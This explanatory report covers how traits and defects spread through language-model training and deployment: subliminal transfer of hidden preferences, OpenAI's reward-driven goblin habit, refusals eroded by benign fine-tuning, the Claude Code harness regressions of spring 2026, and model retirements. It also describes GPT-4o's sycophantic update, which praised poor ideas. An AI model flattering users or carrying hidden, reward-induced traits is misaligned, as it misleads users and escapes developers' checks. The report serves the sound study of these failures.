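| Same initial parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first three rows are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters, and the last pairs Pythia with OLMo models. Transfer between unrelated models therefore happens but is usually slight, although one student in the third row rose by 61 points. Tang, Anand and Paulo also obtained transfer with full fine-tuning, so it doesn't require LoRA, at least in a model this small.

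In one study, simple number frequencies carried part of the signal. Pythia students trained on random numbers drawn at the same frequencies as the teacher's sequences kept 40–92% of the transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued that even shuffling the numbers destroys the signal, citing experiments on larger, instruction-tuned models. Both findings may be right for the models tested, since in OLMo the random numbers preserved only 5–36% of the transfer.

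Whether an inherited trait shows up can also depend on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. With the same prompt at test time, 50.4% of the student's answers to questions about its favourite animal mentioned wolves. With no system prompt, only 12.9% did, compared with a baseline of 8.9%. A developer who tests a model under one prompt and releases it under another could easily miss an inherited trait.

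Harmless preferences for animals are not the only traits that can pass this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters by training on a more capable teacher's answers to general instructions. Biases can also pass between model families through ordinary text, even after a filter has removed every mention of the subject, though this may be a different phenomenon. Feng and colleagues note that people and language models can often spot faint traces of the bias in such text, whereas *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) stresses that none of the defences tried in the original experiment detected it reliably.

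The practical risk is greatest when a developer fine-tunes a checkpoint on text generated by another model derived from that checkpoint. This is a natural choice because the other model is available and its output has a suitable style.

### OpenAI's goblins

In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced a more visible habit through its training data. Its models had begun to use goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in metaphors. The word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025.

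The investigation made progress with GPT-5.4, when staff noticed that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. During training, a reward signal had scored answers on how well they fitted the personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, it tended to give answers to the same task higher scores if they mentioned goblins or gremlins.

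The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded answers showed the habit, some of the model's answers became training examples, and further training on them strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as other overused creatures such as raccoons and pigeons.

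OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of goblins and other creatures out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. It mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex to suppress these mentions. The instruction hides the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command that lets users delete the instruction so that the mentions return.

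OpenAI's account is convincing about the reward, which the company measured directly. It explains less fully how the habit reached GPT-5.5, because finding the words in the training data does not show how much of the increase they caused. OpenAI also does not say whether GPT-5.5 started from an earlier model's checkpoint, so reused data is the better supported route. OpenAI could at least filter for the word "goblin", whereas no list of forbidden words would have detected the preference for owls in Cloud's number sequences.

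### How harmless training weakens refusals

Developers of chat models train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm. A model often loses these refusals when a company fine-tunes it, even on harmless data. The company would probably expect the refusals to stay, since nothing in the data contradicts them.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets. They repeated each run with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. They gave each of the 138 resulting models 288 harmful requests, and two other language models judged whether each answer complied. The judges agreed on 98.7% of the answers from models trained with LoRA.

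Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 models. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters complied with 0.7% of these requests. It complied with 34% to 59% after LoRA training on general instructions or programming tasks, and with 53.5% to 84.4% after full fine-tuning on the same kinds of data. The worst result was 91.7%, from a version of Ministral, although the original already complied with 24.3%.

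Refusals could weaken after very little training. The LoRA runs used 1,600 examples in 200 steps. In runs that ended with weaker refusals, harmful compliance had typically risen by 9 points after 25 steps, out of a final rise of 22.

The type of data made a large difference. Three of the datasets consisted of varied instructions with helpful answers, and 81 of the 90 models trained on them passed the 10-point threshold. The other two contained school mathematics problems and medical exam questions, and only 3 of the 48 models trained on them passed. Those three models were all versions of OLMo 2 trained on the mathematics problems. A developer therefore cannot assume that a narrow dataset is safe, though it is much more likely to be safe than a broad one.

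One possible explanation is that the models had forgotten which requests were harmful. To test this, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in each original model. They then applied these probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

At the end of the user's request, the probes still classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly in every model, including those that now complied with most harmful ones. The change appeared at the last marker before the answer begins. Cao and colleagues measured the gap between the probes' average scores for harmful and harmless requests, relative to the spread of the scores. At this marker, the gap had typically fallen to 38% of its original value in the models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. At the original threshold, the probes now missed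 a median of 39% of harmful requests. The most natural reading is that the models kept the information that a request was harmful, but it had less influence at the point where the answer starts. However, a probe only shows what someone can read from a model's internal state, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the model itself uses the same information.

Harmless data exercises neither an old defect nor refusals, yet it leaves the defect alone and damages the refusals, probably because refusals share more with the new task. Every training answer begins at the same position, right after that last marker, so training can alter what happens there for any kind of request. Similarly, if the delivery model had a third parameter, a fixed loading time added to every estimate, training on records from a snowless city would change the loading time and therefore every prediction for a snowy day.

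Developers therefore face a trade-off when choosing a training method. Full fine-tuning made image models less vulnerable to attacks prepared on sibling models, though not to the attack that used only the backbone, and it greatly reduced subliminal transfer in most experiments. But in Llama it also damaged refusals more than the other methods tested. No single experiment has measured all of these effects in the same models. Still, a method that moves the parameters further from the original can remove properties the developer wanted to keep along with the unwanted ones.

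### Family trees on public hubs

Fine-tuned models are often fine-tuned again. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps which models were derived from which among 1.86 million on Hugging Face, the largest public collection. Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were quantizations, which are copies that store the same parameters less precisely to save memory. The other five were fine-tuned versions, and only two of those had children of their own.

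How far a defect can spread depends on where it enters such a tree. A fault in IBM's original could affect all 146 descendants, though each round of training may correct it. A fault in one of the 16 childless models would affect no other model. In other families, the most important model may be further down the tree. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) examined 143 relatives of Qwen 2.5 7B and found that an instruction-tuned version had more connections than any other model, including the base model. Many developers therefore start with any refusals or quirks that version gained from instruction tuning.

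A weakness in a shared backbone can also affect products that do different jobs. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, point out that applications for classifying images, estimating depth and answering questions about pictures may all use the same backbone. They altered images to disrupt the backbone, so that one image could affect several of these tasks.

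Tracing a defect through a model family tree requires records, and these get thinner with each generation. About 67% of the models on Hugging Face had a model card, which describes a model's uses and risks. Almost every model with a recorded parent or child had one, but a child's card was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derived models had cards labelled as automatically generated. Laufer and colleagues compared related models using these cards and other listed details, not the models' behaviour, so their map shows where a defect could spread but not whether any has.

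The recorded links are also incomplete, since they depend on what developers choose to declare. Researchers are trying to recover the missing links from the models' parameters. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) attempts this, but assumes that every model in the tree is available. This assumption will often be false on a public hub, because a company may fine-tune a model privately several times and publish only the last version.

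### Retraining, selective reuse and testing

Training a new model from scratch removes every inherited parameter, but few developers can afford it. If the original model was trained on 10 trillion tokens and the fine-tuning data has 1,600 examples of 300 tokens each, starting again means processing about 20 million times as much text. Retraining also would not remove a defect that comes from the data, so a new model trained on OpenAI's unfiltered examples could still learn to talk about goblins.

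SeaM reuses only some of a trained model's parameters. It marks each parameter 1 (keep) or 0 (remove) and searches for the marks that minimize the sum of the model's error on the new task and the fraction of parameters kept. For example, keeping every parameter with an error of 0.25 gives a total of 1.25, while keeping a tenth of them with an error of 0.30 gives 0.40, so the search selects the smaller model. In tests on image classifiers, Qi and colleagues removed about 90% of the parameters on average, cut running time by 42% and reduced inherited defects by 57%. Accuracy on the new task improved slightly.

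These results may not carry over to chat models. The search keeps whatever helps on the new task, and refusing doesn't help on a dataset of harmless instructions, so the search may discard the parameters that produce refusals. To preserve them, a developer would have to include harmful requests and refusals in the data that guides the search, along with examples of every other property worth keeping.

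GlitchPatch repairs faulty tokens with less computation and without changing the model's parameters. Wherever a faulty token appears in the input, GlitchPatch replaces it with a sequence of healthy tokens that spells the same text. This repaired 85% of the faulty tokens on average. Preparing the replacements took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight A100 processors, and developers have to prepare them again whenever they fine-tune the model. Deleting the rules that create faulty tokens, so that the tokenizer splits the text into smaller pieces, can break other tokens because the rules depend on one another. Deleting the rule for "rastructure" also broke "Infrastructure", which the tokenizer builds from it, and deleting all such rules increased the total number of faults.

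Targeted testing takes the least work, though it only finds defects and doesn't fix them. Running 288 harmful requests through a model and limiting each answer to 128 tokens, as Cao and colleagues did, is a small job compared with the fine-tuning itself. It would have exposed every large loss of refusals in their experiment. Unknown defects are harder to find because nobody has written a test for them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution called weight lens, which examines a model's parameters instead of its answers. It identified the hidden trait in nearly every student model they trained, though the researchers had planted a trait in each of these models.

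A test result also applies only to the specific model tested. In the refusal experiment, models that differed only in their random seed had harmful compliance rates up to 26 points apart, and in 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, some seeds passed the 10-point threshold while others did not. A developer who repeats a successful fine-tuning run with the same data and settings therefore has to test the refusals again. Because the training runs are small, a developer can also take advantage of this variation by repeating the same run three times and releasing the version that refuses best.

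## Claude Code, spring 2026: changes around an unchanged model

In March and April 2026, three changes to the software around Anthropic's language models made its coding agent, Claude Code, worse at programming. A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that assembles the model's input, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces all three faults to the harness. The changes did not affect the servers running the models or the API, the interface through which other companies' programs use the same models.

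| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning cleared on every turn after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

### A default that users never set

These models can write out their reasoning before answering or calling a tool, and an effort setting controls how much they write. More reasoning usually gives better results, but it takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. Claude Code ran Opus 4.6 at high effort when the model came out in February, and some users found it reasoned so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable, so the company made medium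 the default.

Suppose two programmers both want high effort. One selects it with a command, and the other does nothing because she sees that high is already the default. They get the same service until 4 March, when the default changes to medium and the second programmer's setting changes with it. The harness can't distinguish her from someone with no preference, because neither has stored a choice. For people who rely on a default, its value is an unwritten part of the interface contract. GitHub's tool server raised the same problem when its default for new repositories changed from public to private.

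Anthropic did announce the change. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, wrote that the team tries not to change settings on users' behalf, so it introduced this one with a dialog that let them opt out. Most users stayed on medium, even after Anthropic added more reminders. Some were probably content with it, but one person replied to Cherny that they noticed only when the output got much worse, and had lost perhaps a day's work. Anthropic now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff".

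The default soon changed again. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* says that existing users who had never set an effort level would switch automatically to "xhigh", one step above high. This time the likely harm was that users would use up their allowance faster, not that they would get worse code. Anyone who depends on a particular level is safer setting it explicitly, even when it matches the default.

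Average scores can hide much of the effect of reasoning effort. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) had Opus 4.7 build the same web application 18 times at high effort and 18 times at xhigh. An evaluator scored 14 features, giving three points if a feature worked at once and two if the model repaired it after one prompt. Five of the high-effort runs were perfect on the first attempt, compared with 16 at xhigh. But repaired faults lowered the average score by only 0.9 points out of 42 at high effort and 0.2 at xhigh. Six further xhigh runs with a short visual design instruction produced only one perfect result. The experiment covered a single task and does not show how much users lost by going from high to medium effort.

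### Reasoning cleared on every turn

A language model keeps nothing between requests, so Claude Code sends the whole conversation every time, including earlier reasoning, tool calls and results. The servers cache recently processed text to avoid processing it all again. According to Anthropic, the servers can reuse cached text only up to the first point where the new request differs from the old one.

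The cache also expires when a session is idle. In a reply to the user 6keZbCECT2uB, Cherny gave the extreme example of someone returning to a 900,000-token conversation after an hour. All of it would need to be processed again, using a significant part of the person's allowance. Since the cache was already lost by then, Anthropic chose to remove old reasoning from the first request after the break to make it shorter and cheaper.

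Claude Code used a request setting that limits how many turns keep their reasoning, and set the limit to one. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, a turn starts with a user's message and continues while the model calls tools and receives results. The turn in progress counts towards the limit, so when the user sends a new message, the API removes the reasoning from every earlier turn. The API edits only the copy it passes to the model, and the client program keeps the full history.

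The setting therefore applied only to the request that carried it. Anthropic's engineers wanted to clear the reasoning once, and only the harness could ensure that, by leaving the setting out of the next request. But after one idle hour, the harness included the setting in every request until the program closed, and the API correctly cleared the reasoning each time.

Suppose a user works for three turns, takes a long lunch and returns for three more. The table shows what happens to the reasoning written after the break.

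| Request | Reasoning the model should have received | Reasoning it received |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 4, new message | None yet | None |
| Turn 4, after a tool result | Turn 4 so far | Turn 4 so far |
| Turn 5, new message | Turn 4 | None |
| Turn 6, new message | Turns 4 and 5 | None |

In turn 4, the model might work out that a billing program must store its dates in universal time because a tax report depends on them, and so change only how the dates appear on screen. In turn 5, the user asks it to make the dates consistent. The model can still see the files and its edit, but no longer has the reason for it. It may investigate again, or convert the stored dates and break the tax report. The spacecraft engineers had a similar difficulty when they inherited equations for their GPS units without the reasons behind them.

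The problem got worse when a user sent a follow-up message while the model was using a tool. The message started a new turn, and the API removed the reasoning about the task still under way.

The fault also made sessions more expensive. Suppose a conversation has 100,000 tokens, of which turn 4 added the last 40,000, and reading a token from the cache costs a tenth as much as processing it. Turn 5 should cost about as much as processing 10,000 tokens. But removing the reasoning at the start of turn 4 changes the text from that point, so the servers must process the last 40,000 tokens again. The cost rises to that of processing about 46,000 tokens, and something similar happens on every later turn. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected, although the original change was supposed to save them tokens.

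### A length limit written for Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so while preparing Claude Code for the model's release, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal tests and released the line with the model on 16 April.

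Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 also received the line. Like Grok's retired instructions, a correction meant for one model affects any other model that receives it. To prevent this, the ordinary software around the model would need a check, such as sending the line only when the user has selected Opus 4.7.

After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Restricting the line to Opus 4.7, the model it was written for, would therefore have protected only the older models.

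Anthropic says that the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, but does not explain how. The text between tool calls may have helped the model. The model rereads its own remarks at the next step, so a plan or warning that does not fit into 25 words may be missing when the model needs it. Anthropic also says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems.

### Why finding the causes took weeks

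Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. The changes affected different people at different times. On 1 April, users on the default setting had medium effort, and those who had resumed an idle session were also losing reasoning. A week later, the default was back to high effort, but resumed sessions were still faulty. Together, the changes looked like a general, inconsistent decline, much as the server faults of 2025 had.

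The clearing bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. To see it, a tester had to leave a session idle for an hour and then send at least two messages, because the first reply after the break was supposed to lack the old reasoning. Anthropic calls this a corner case, which may be true of its tests, but 6keZbCECT2uB and others replied that they often left sessions idle for hours or days.

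Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug. One changed how the servers queued messages, but only for staff. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even tests of the public version missed it. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff were also using different builds from customers. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

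A drop of 3% is also hard to measure. Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks and a change lowers this to 57%. In a test of 50 tasks, chance alone can move the result by 14 points in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a tester would need about 4,200 separate tasks for each version, or fewer if both versions ran on the same tasks.

The same difficulty affected Marginlab's independent tracker, which tests the latest Claude Code release daily and is described in FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. On 6 April, while two of the faults were active, the tracker still read "Nominal", as a commenter noted in StanAngeloff's thread *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested the newer Opus 5 on 45 hard tasks. With a year-old release of Claude Code,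 which did no extended reasoning, the model solved 34, compared with 35 or 36 in the control runs. Either Opus 5 hardly needed extended reasoning for those tasks, or 45 tasks were too few to show the difference.

Similar regressions occur in other harnesses. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li et al., 2026) tested 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code on 50 tasks without changing the model. The share of tasks solved did not improve significantly, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Every quality regression it documented had passed the project's automated checks. Changes to context management, the part of a harness that controls what the model sees, were among those most often associated with a decline. Anthropic's clearing bug was in Claude Code's context management.

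### Measurements that do not quite fit

The best-known outside evidence is an audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, which LeadDev attributes to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, the audit text posted by benvanik (2026), reports that the agent read 6.6 files for every edit between 30 January and 12 February, but 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits made to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%.

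These figures support the complaints, but much of the fall happened too early to fit Anthropic's explanation. The ratio had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the default changed.

The audit has weaknesses. It covers one group of projects, and Claude itself wrote the analysis. The weekly ratio had also fallen from 21.8 to 6.3 during what the audit treats as the good period, which suggests that the ratio depends heavily on the kind of work. A large increase in the number of concurrent agents may have affected the March figures, though it came too late to explain February's. The audit also links the decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning from users. Cherny replied that the change affected only the display, and that the missing text had probably skewed the analysis.

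But Cherny also mentioned a change on 9 February that fits the timing better. Opus 4.6 had arrived with "adaptive thinking", which lets the model adjust how much it reasons. A few hours after that comment, having read five transcripts from another user, Cherny reported that every request had used high effort, yet the turns in which the model invented facts contained no reasoning. He suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to those turns, and suggested switching it off. One user said this helped enormously, while another still got poor results.

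Willison (2026) concluded from Anthropic's April report that the models "were not to blame". That is a fair reading of the three faults the report describes, which Anthropic could trace to particular changes and reverse. But the report does not mention adaptive thinking, in which the model decides when to reason, and the transcripts suggest that these decisions may have contributed to some of the other complaints.

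### What Anthropic promised to change

During the investigation, Anthropic reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. With access to all the relevant code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the clearing bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the test covered one bug that the investigators already knew about, with no count of false alarms. Opus 4.7 also came out three weeks after the bug did. Anthropic is now giving its reviewer access to more repositories, which should help with faults that span more than one program.

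The company also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It found the harm from the length limit this way, so the remedy fits the fault. Developers have new guidance to apply changes meant for a specific model only to that model. More staff will use the exact public build, although the display change would still have hidden the clearing bug from most of them.

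Changes that might make the agent less capable will get a longer trial period and a gradual rollout. This policy would have covered the lower default effort, but might not have covered the clearing of old reasoning, which the engineers saw as an efficiency improvement.

Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits and opened an account on X to explain product decisions. Fortune (2026) reports that by then several users had cancelled their subscriptions, and some said they felt "gaslit" by the company's response. An executive quoted by LeadDev welcomed the report but noted that it came about seven weeks after the first change.

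The published list does not include a test of resumed sessions. Engineers could write one that moves the program's clock forward an hour, sends two messages and checks that the second API request no longer includes the instruction to clear reasoning.

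## Replacing the model beneath an application

In Claude Code, the software changed while the models stayed the same. Companies that build on a provider's model often have the opposite problem, because the provider replaces the model while their code and prompts stay the same. Results can then get worse, since the developers adjusted their prompts to the old model's behavior.

### Names that move and versions that expire

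A developer selects a model by putting its name in each request. Some names are aliases, which the provider can point at a newer model. Google, for example, has offered aliases that point to the latest stable version of a Gemini model, so an application that uses one can get a new model without any change to its code. A pinned version, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, always refers to the same model. A name without a date can also be fixed. Anthropic's `claude-opus-4-5` is a shorter name for the dated version `claude-opus-4-5-20251101`.

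Pinning a version works only until the provider retires it. Requests then fail, typically with a 404 ("not found") error, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google. The table shows how much notice providers promise. The OpenAI row comes from OpenAI's list of deprecations, and the Google row comes from Kim (2026), *When the Model Retires*.

| Provider | Promised notice | Recent example |
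|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants; previews may get about two weeks | GPT-5: announced 11 June 2026, shutdown 11 December |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5: announced 23 November 2026, retirement 22 January 2027 |
| Google | An earliest shutdown date for generally available models; at least two weeks for previews | Gemini 2.0 Flash: shut down 1 June 2026 |

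OpenAI sometimes gives less than six months' notice. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its API on 14 January 2027, and its list includes no reason for the three-month notice. Anthropic also publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model, which is a year after release for its newest models. Cloud companies that run Claude on their own platforms set different retirement dates.

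A company that has fine-tuned a provider's model loses its version when the provider retires the original. On 6 January 2027, OpenAI will stop its remaining self-service customers from starting new fine-tuning jobs, and on 14 January, anyone with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose it. They will have to start training any replacement on OpenAI's service before 6 January or move to something else.

A new model can also reject settings that the old one accepted. Many applications set a "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards return an error if a request sets this to anything but the default, and Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 removed the setting for every model. A developer who changes only the model's name may therefore find that every request fails, though this kind of failure is easy to notice.

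### Late migrations

Kim searched GitHub for changes that moved applications away from retired models. The search found 3,933 changes involving models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had shut down by the time of the search. Two people checked a sample, and Kim used their judgements to correct for false matches. Kim estimated that 82% of the genuine changes came after the model's shutdown date.

The checkers classed 40% of the late changes as repairs, 45% as planned changes that mentioned no fault, and 14% as tidying lists of models, so the 82% figure does not mean that 82% of the applications broke. The search also missed applications whose developers abandoned the project or never recorded the change.

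In about 8% of the genuine migrations, the application had failed without showing an error because it caught the retired model's error and returned something else, such as an empty result or an apology. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

Longer notice seems to help, but across 13 retirements the link between notice and lateness was moderate and could be due to chance (p = 0.06). About 89% of the moves away from Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, came late, compared with 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. The Assistants API was an interface, though, so leaving it meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged planning. A preview version of GPT-4 that could read images had six months' notice, and 97% of the recorded changes still came late.

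Experience did not make developers more punctual. In projects that went through two or more retirements, 73% of changes were late both the first time and afterwards. Code that could already switch between providers needed less work to change, but 70% of those changes were still late. An automatic check is a more promising remedy. OpenAI's API can return a model's shutdown date, so a team could make its build fail a month before that date. Kim recommends a similar check and thinks it would have prevented most of the late changes.

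### Gains that contain losses

Suppose a company tests an old and a new model on the same 1,000 cases, and accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. The new model gets 90 cases right that the old one got wrong, but it also gets 40 wrong that the old one got right, which are called negative flips.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 760 | 40 |
| **Old model wrong** | 90 | 110 |

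Yan and colleagues introduced the term for image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), and divided the flips by all the cases:

`negative flip rate = (old right and new wrong) / (all cases) = 40 / 1,000 = 4%`

Bansal and colleagues had proposed a related measure in 2019, in a study of people who work with AI systems. A doctor who has learned that a system is reliable on one kind of scan may stop checking those scans. If an update makes the system more accurate overall but worse on that kind, the doctor and system together may do worse than before. Their measure is the share of previously correct cases that remain correct:

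`backward compatibility = (both right) / (old right) = 760 / 800 = 95%`

The other 5% figure is the share of previously working cases that now fail. Sheng and Lu (2026) call this share the negative flip rate in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, so readers need to check each paper's denominator before comparing rates.

The two accuracy scores only loosely limit the number of flips. With accuracies of 80% and 85% on 1,000 cases, there could be no flips, if the new model fixed 50 errors and introduced none, or as many as 150, if the old model got right every case that the new model got wrong.

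Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so a single comparison can suggest a decline that hasn't happened. If the old and new models each get a question right 80% of the time, one trial of each will show a negative flip (old model right, new model wrong) in 16% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.2). To account for this, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three OpenAI models 900 questions 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test showed the drop was unlikely to be due to chance.

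| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | -4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | -3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

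Every row contains both gains and losses. The percentages would probably be lower for an application with easier work, because Xu and Wu chose tests that the models passed only some of the time.

They also checked what a single trial would have shown across nine comparisons, including three for moving directly from GPT-5.4 to Sol. It showed 175 apparent negative flips, but only 87 were on questions that had reliably got worse, and it missed another 115 such questions. A developer who ran each test once would therefore investigate many false alarms and miss more than half of the real losses.

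### Changed behaviour and lost ability

In July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* Accuracy at identifying whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse, but others disputed whether the tests showed that.

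Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the paper measured changes in behaviour, not ability. Every number in the first test was prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime" or zero by always answering "not prime". Their own tests with other numbers suggested that the models were mostly guessing, and that the newer one guessed differently. The June version also began to put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted those answers as failures without first removing the marks.

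The objection is convincing for the programming test but less so for the prime-number test. Chen and colleagues later repeated the latter with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. A model that always gave the same answer would score about 50% on such a test, so the March version, which scored 84%, seems to have been doing more than guessing.

When a program directly runs code that a model writes, extra formatting marks cause a failure however capable the model is. Xu and Wu measured the effect of formatting by scoring the instruction-following test in two ways. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points lower under a looser method that ignored certain surface differences in format. A program that expects an exact format would therefore fail more often after the update, even though a person reading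 the replies might hardly notice the change.

### How prompts, parsers and agents break

In *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025), Tursio describes two forced changes of the model beneath its software, which turns questions in English into database queries. The company built the product on GPT-4-32k and later moved to GPT-4.5-preview. OpenAI soon scheduled that model for retirement with three months' notice, so Tursio moved to GPT-4.1. With the original prompts, GPT-4-32k passed all of Tursio's tests, GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%, and GPT-4.1 passed 98%.

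The failures occurred because the new models did not infer unstated instructions that the old model had inferred. When a user asked for a trend "over time", GPT-4.1 could omit the command that sorts the results by date. Both new models could also misread `TIMES_LATE`, a column unrelated to dates, as a time. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes returned the wrong format or added remarks such as "could not find", which Tursio's parser (the code that reads the model's reply) could not interpret.

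A 98% pass rate may be too low for Tursio's product, because each question triggers 33 model calls on average. Even if a new model mishandles only one call in a thousand, about 3% of questions will include a mishandled call.

Tripathi and colleagues fixed the failures by stating in the prompts what the old model had inferred. The prompt for extracting filters from a question had been a few lines long. The new one specified the brackets, the separators and what to return when there was no filter, and gave worked examples. GPT-4.1 passed every test with the new prompts. The known faults were therefore repairable, but because the same tests guided the repairs, the result is weaker evidence about questions outside the suite.

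*PromptPort* (2026) separates format errors from wrong answers on a larger scale. It had models from several families extract camera and lens details from 37,346 examples and return them as JSON, a standard data format. One Qwen model scored 0.421 when a strict parser read its output and 0.588 after software removed stray formatting. Such repairs are worthwhile, but they do not make models interchangeable. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.569 before the repairs and still 0.499 afterwards.

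*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) found that the most common failure in its tests, formatting marks wrapped around the data, often hid another violation, such as text of the wrong length. It also found that models with similar failure rates failed in different ways, so a repair written for the old model may not suit the new one.

Agents that call tools may be more fragile, though the evidence here is anecdotal. In *Gpt-realtime now shows "Deprecated"*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a company that sells voice-controlled planning software reports that its spoken commands produced the right tool call 98–100% of the time with `gpt-realtime`, about 75% with version 1.5, and 0–20% with version 2. It found version 2.1 even worse. OpenAI recommends that version as the replacement for the original, which it will shut down in January 2027. The company built its whole system around the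 old model and wants to keep it, so its results are probably not typical. In another thread, *Realtime regression in non-English production voice agents*, a developer reports that a newer model told a patient about a neurology department that the clinic did not have, and that the previous version had not made such errors.

### GPT-4o becomes a flatterer

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The model kept its name but became sycophantic, praising poor ideas and encouraging users' anger and doubts. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. The next day it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

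In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, and OpenAI believed the changes had weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

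The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results, which it later called the wrong decision.

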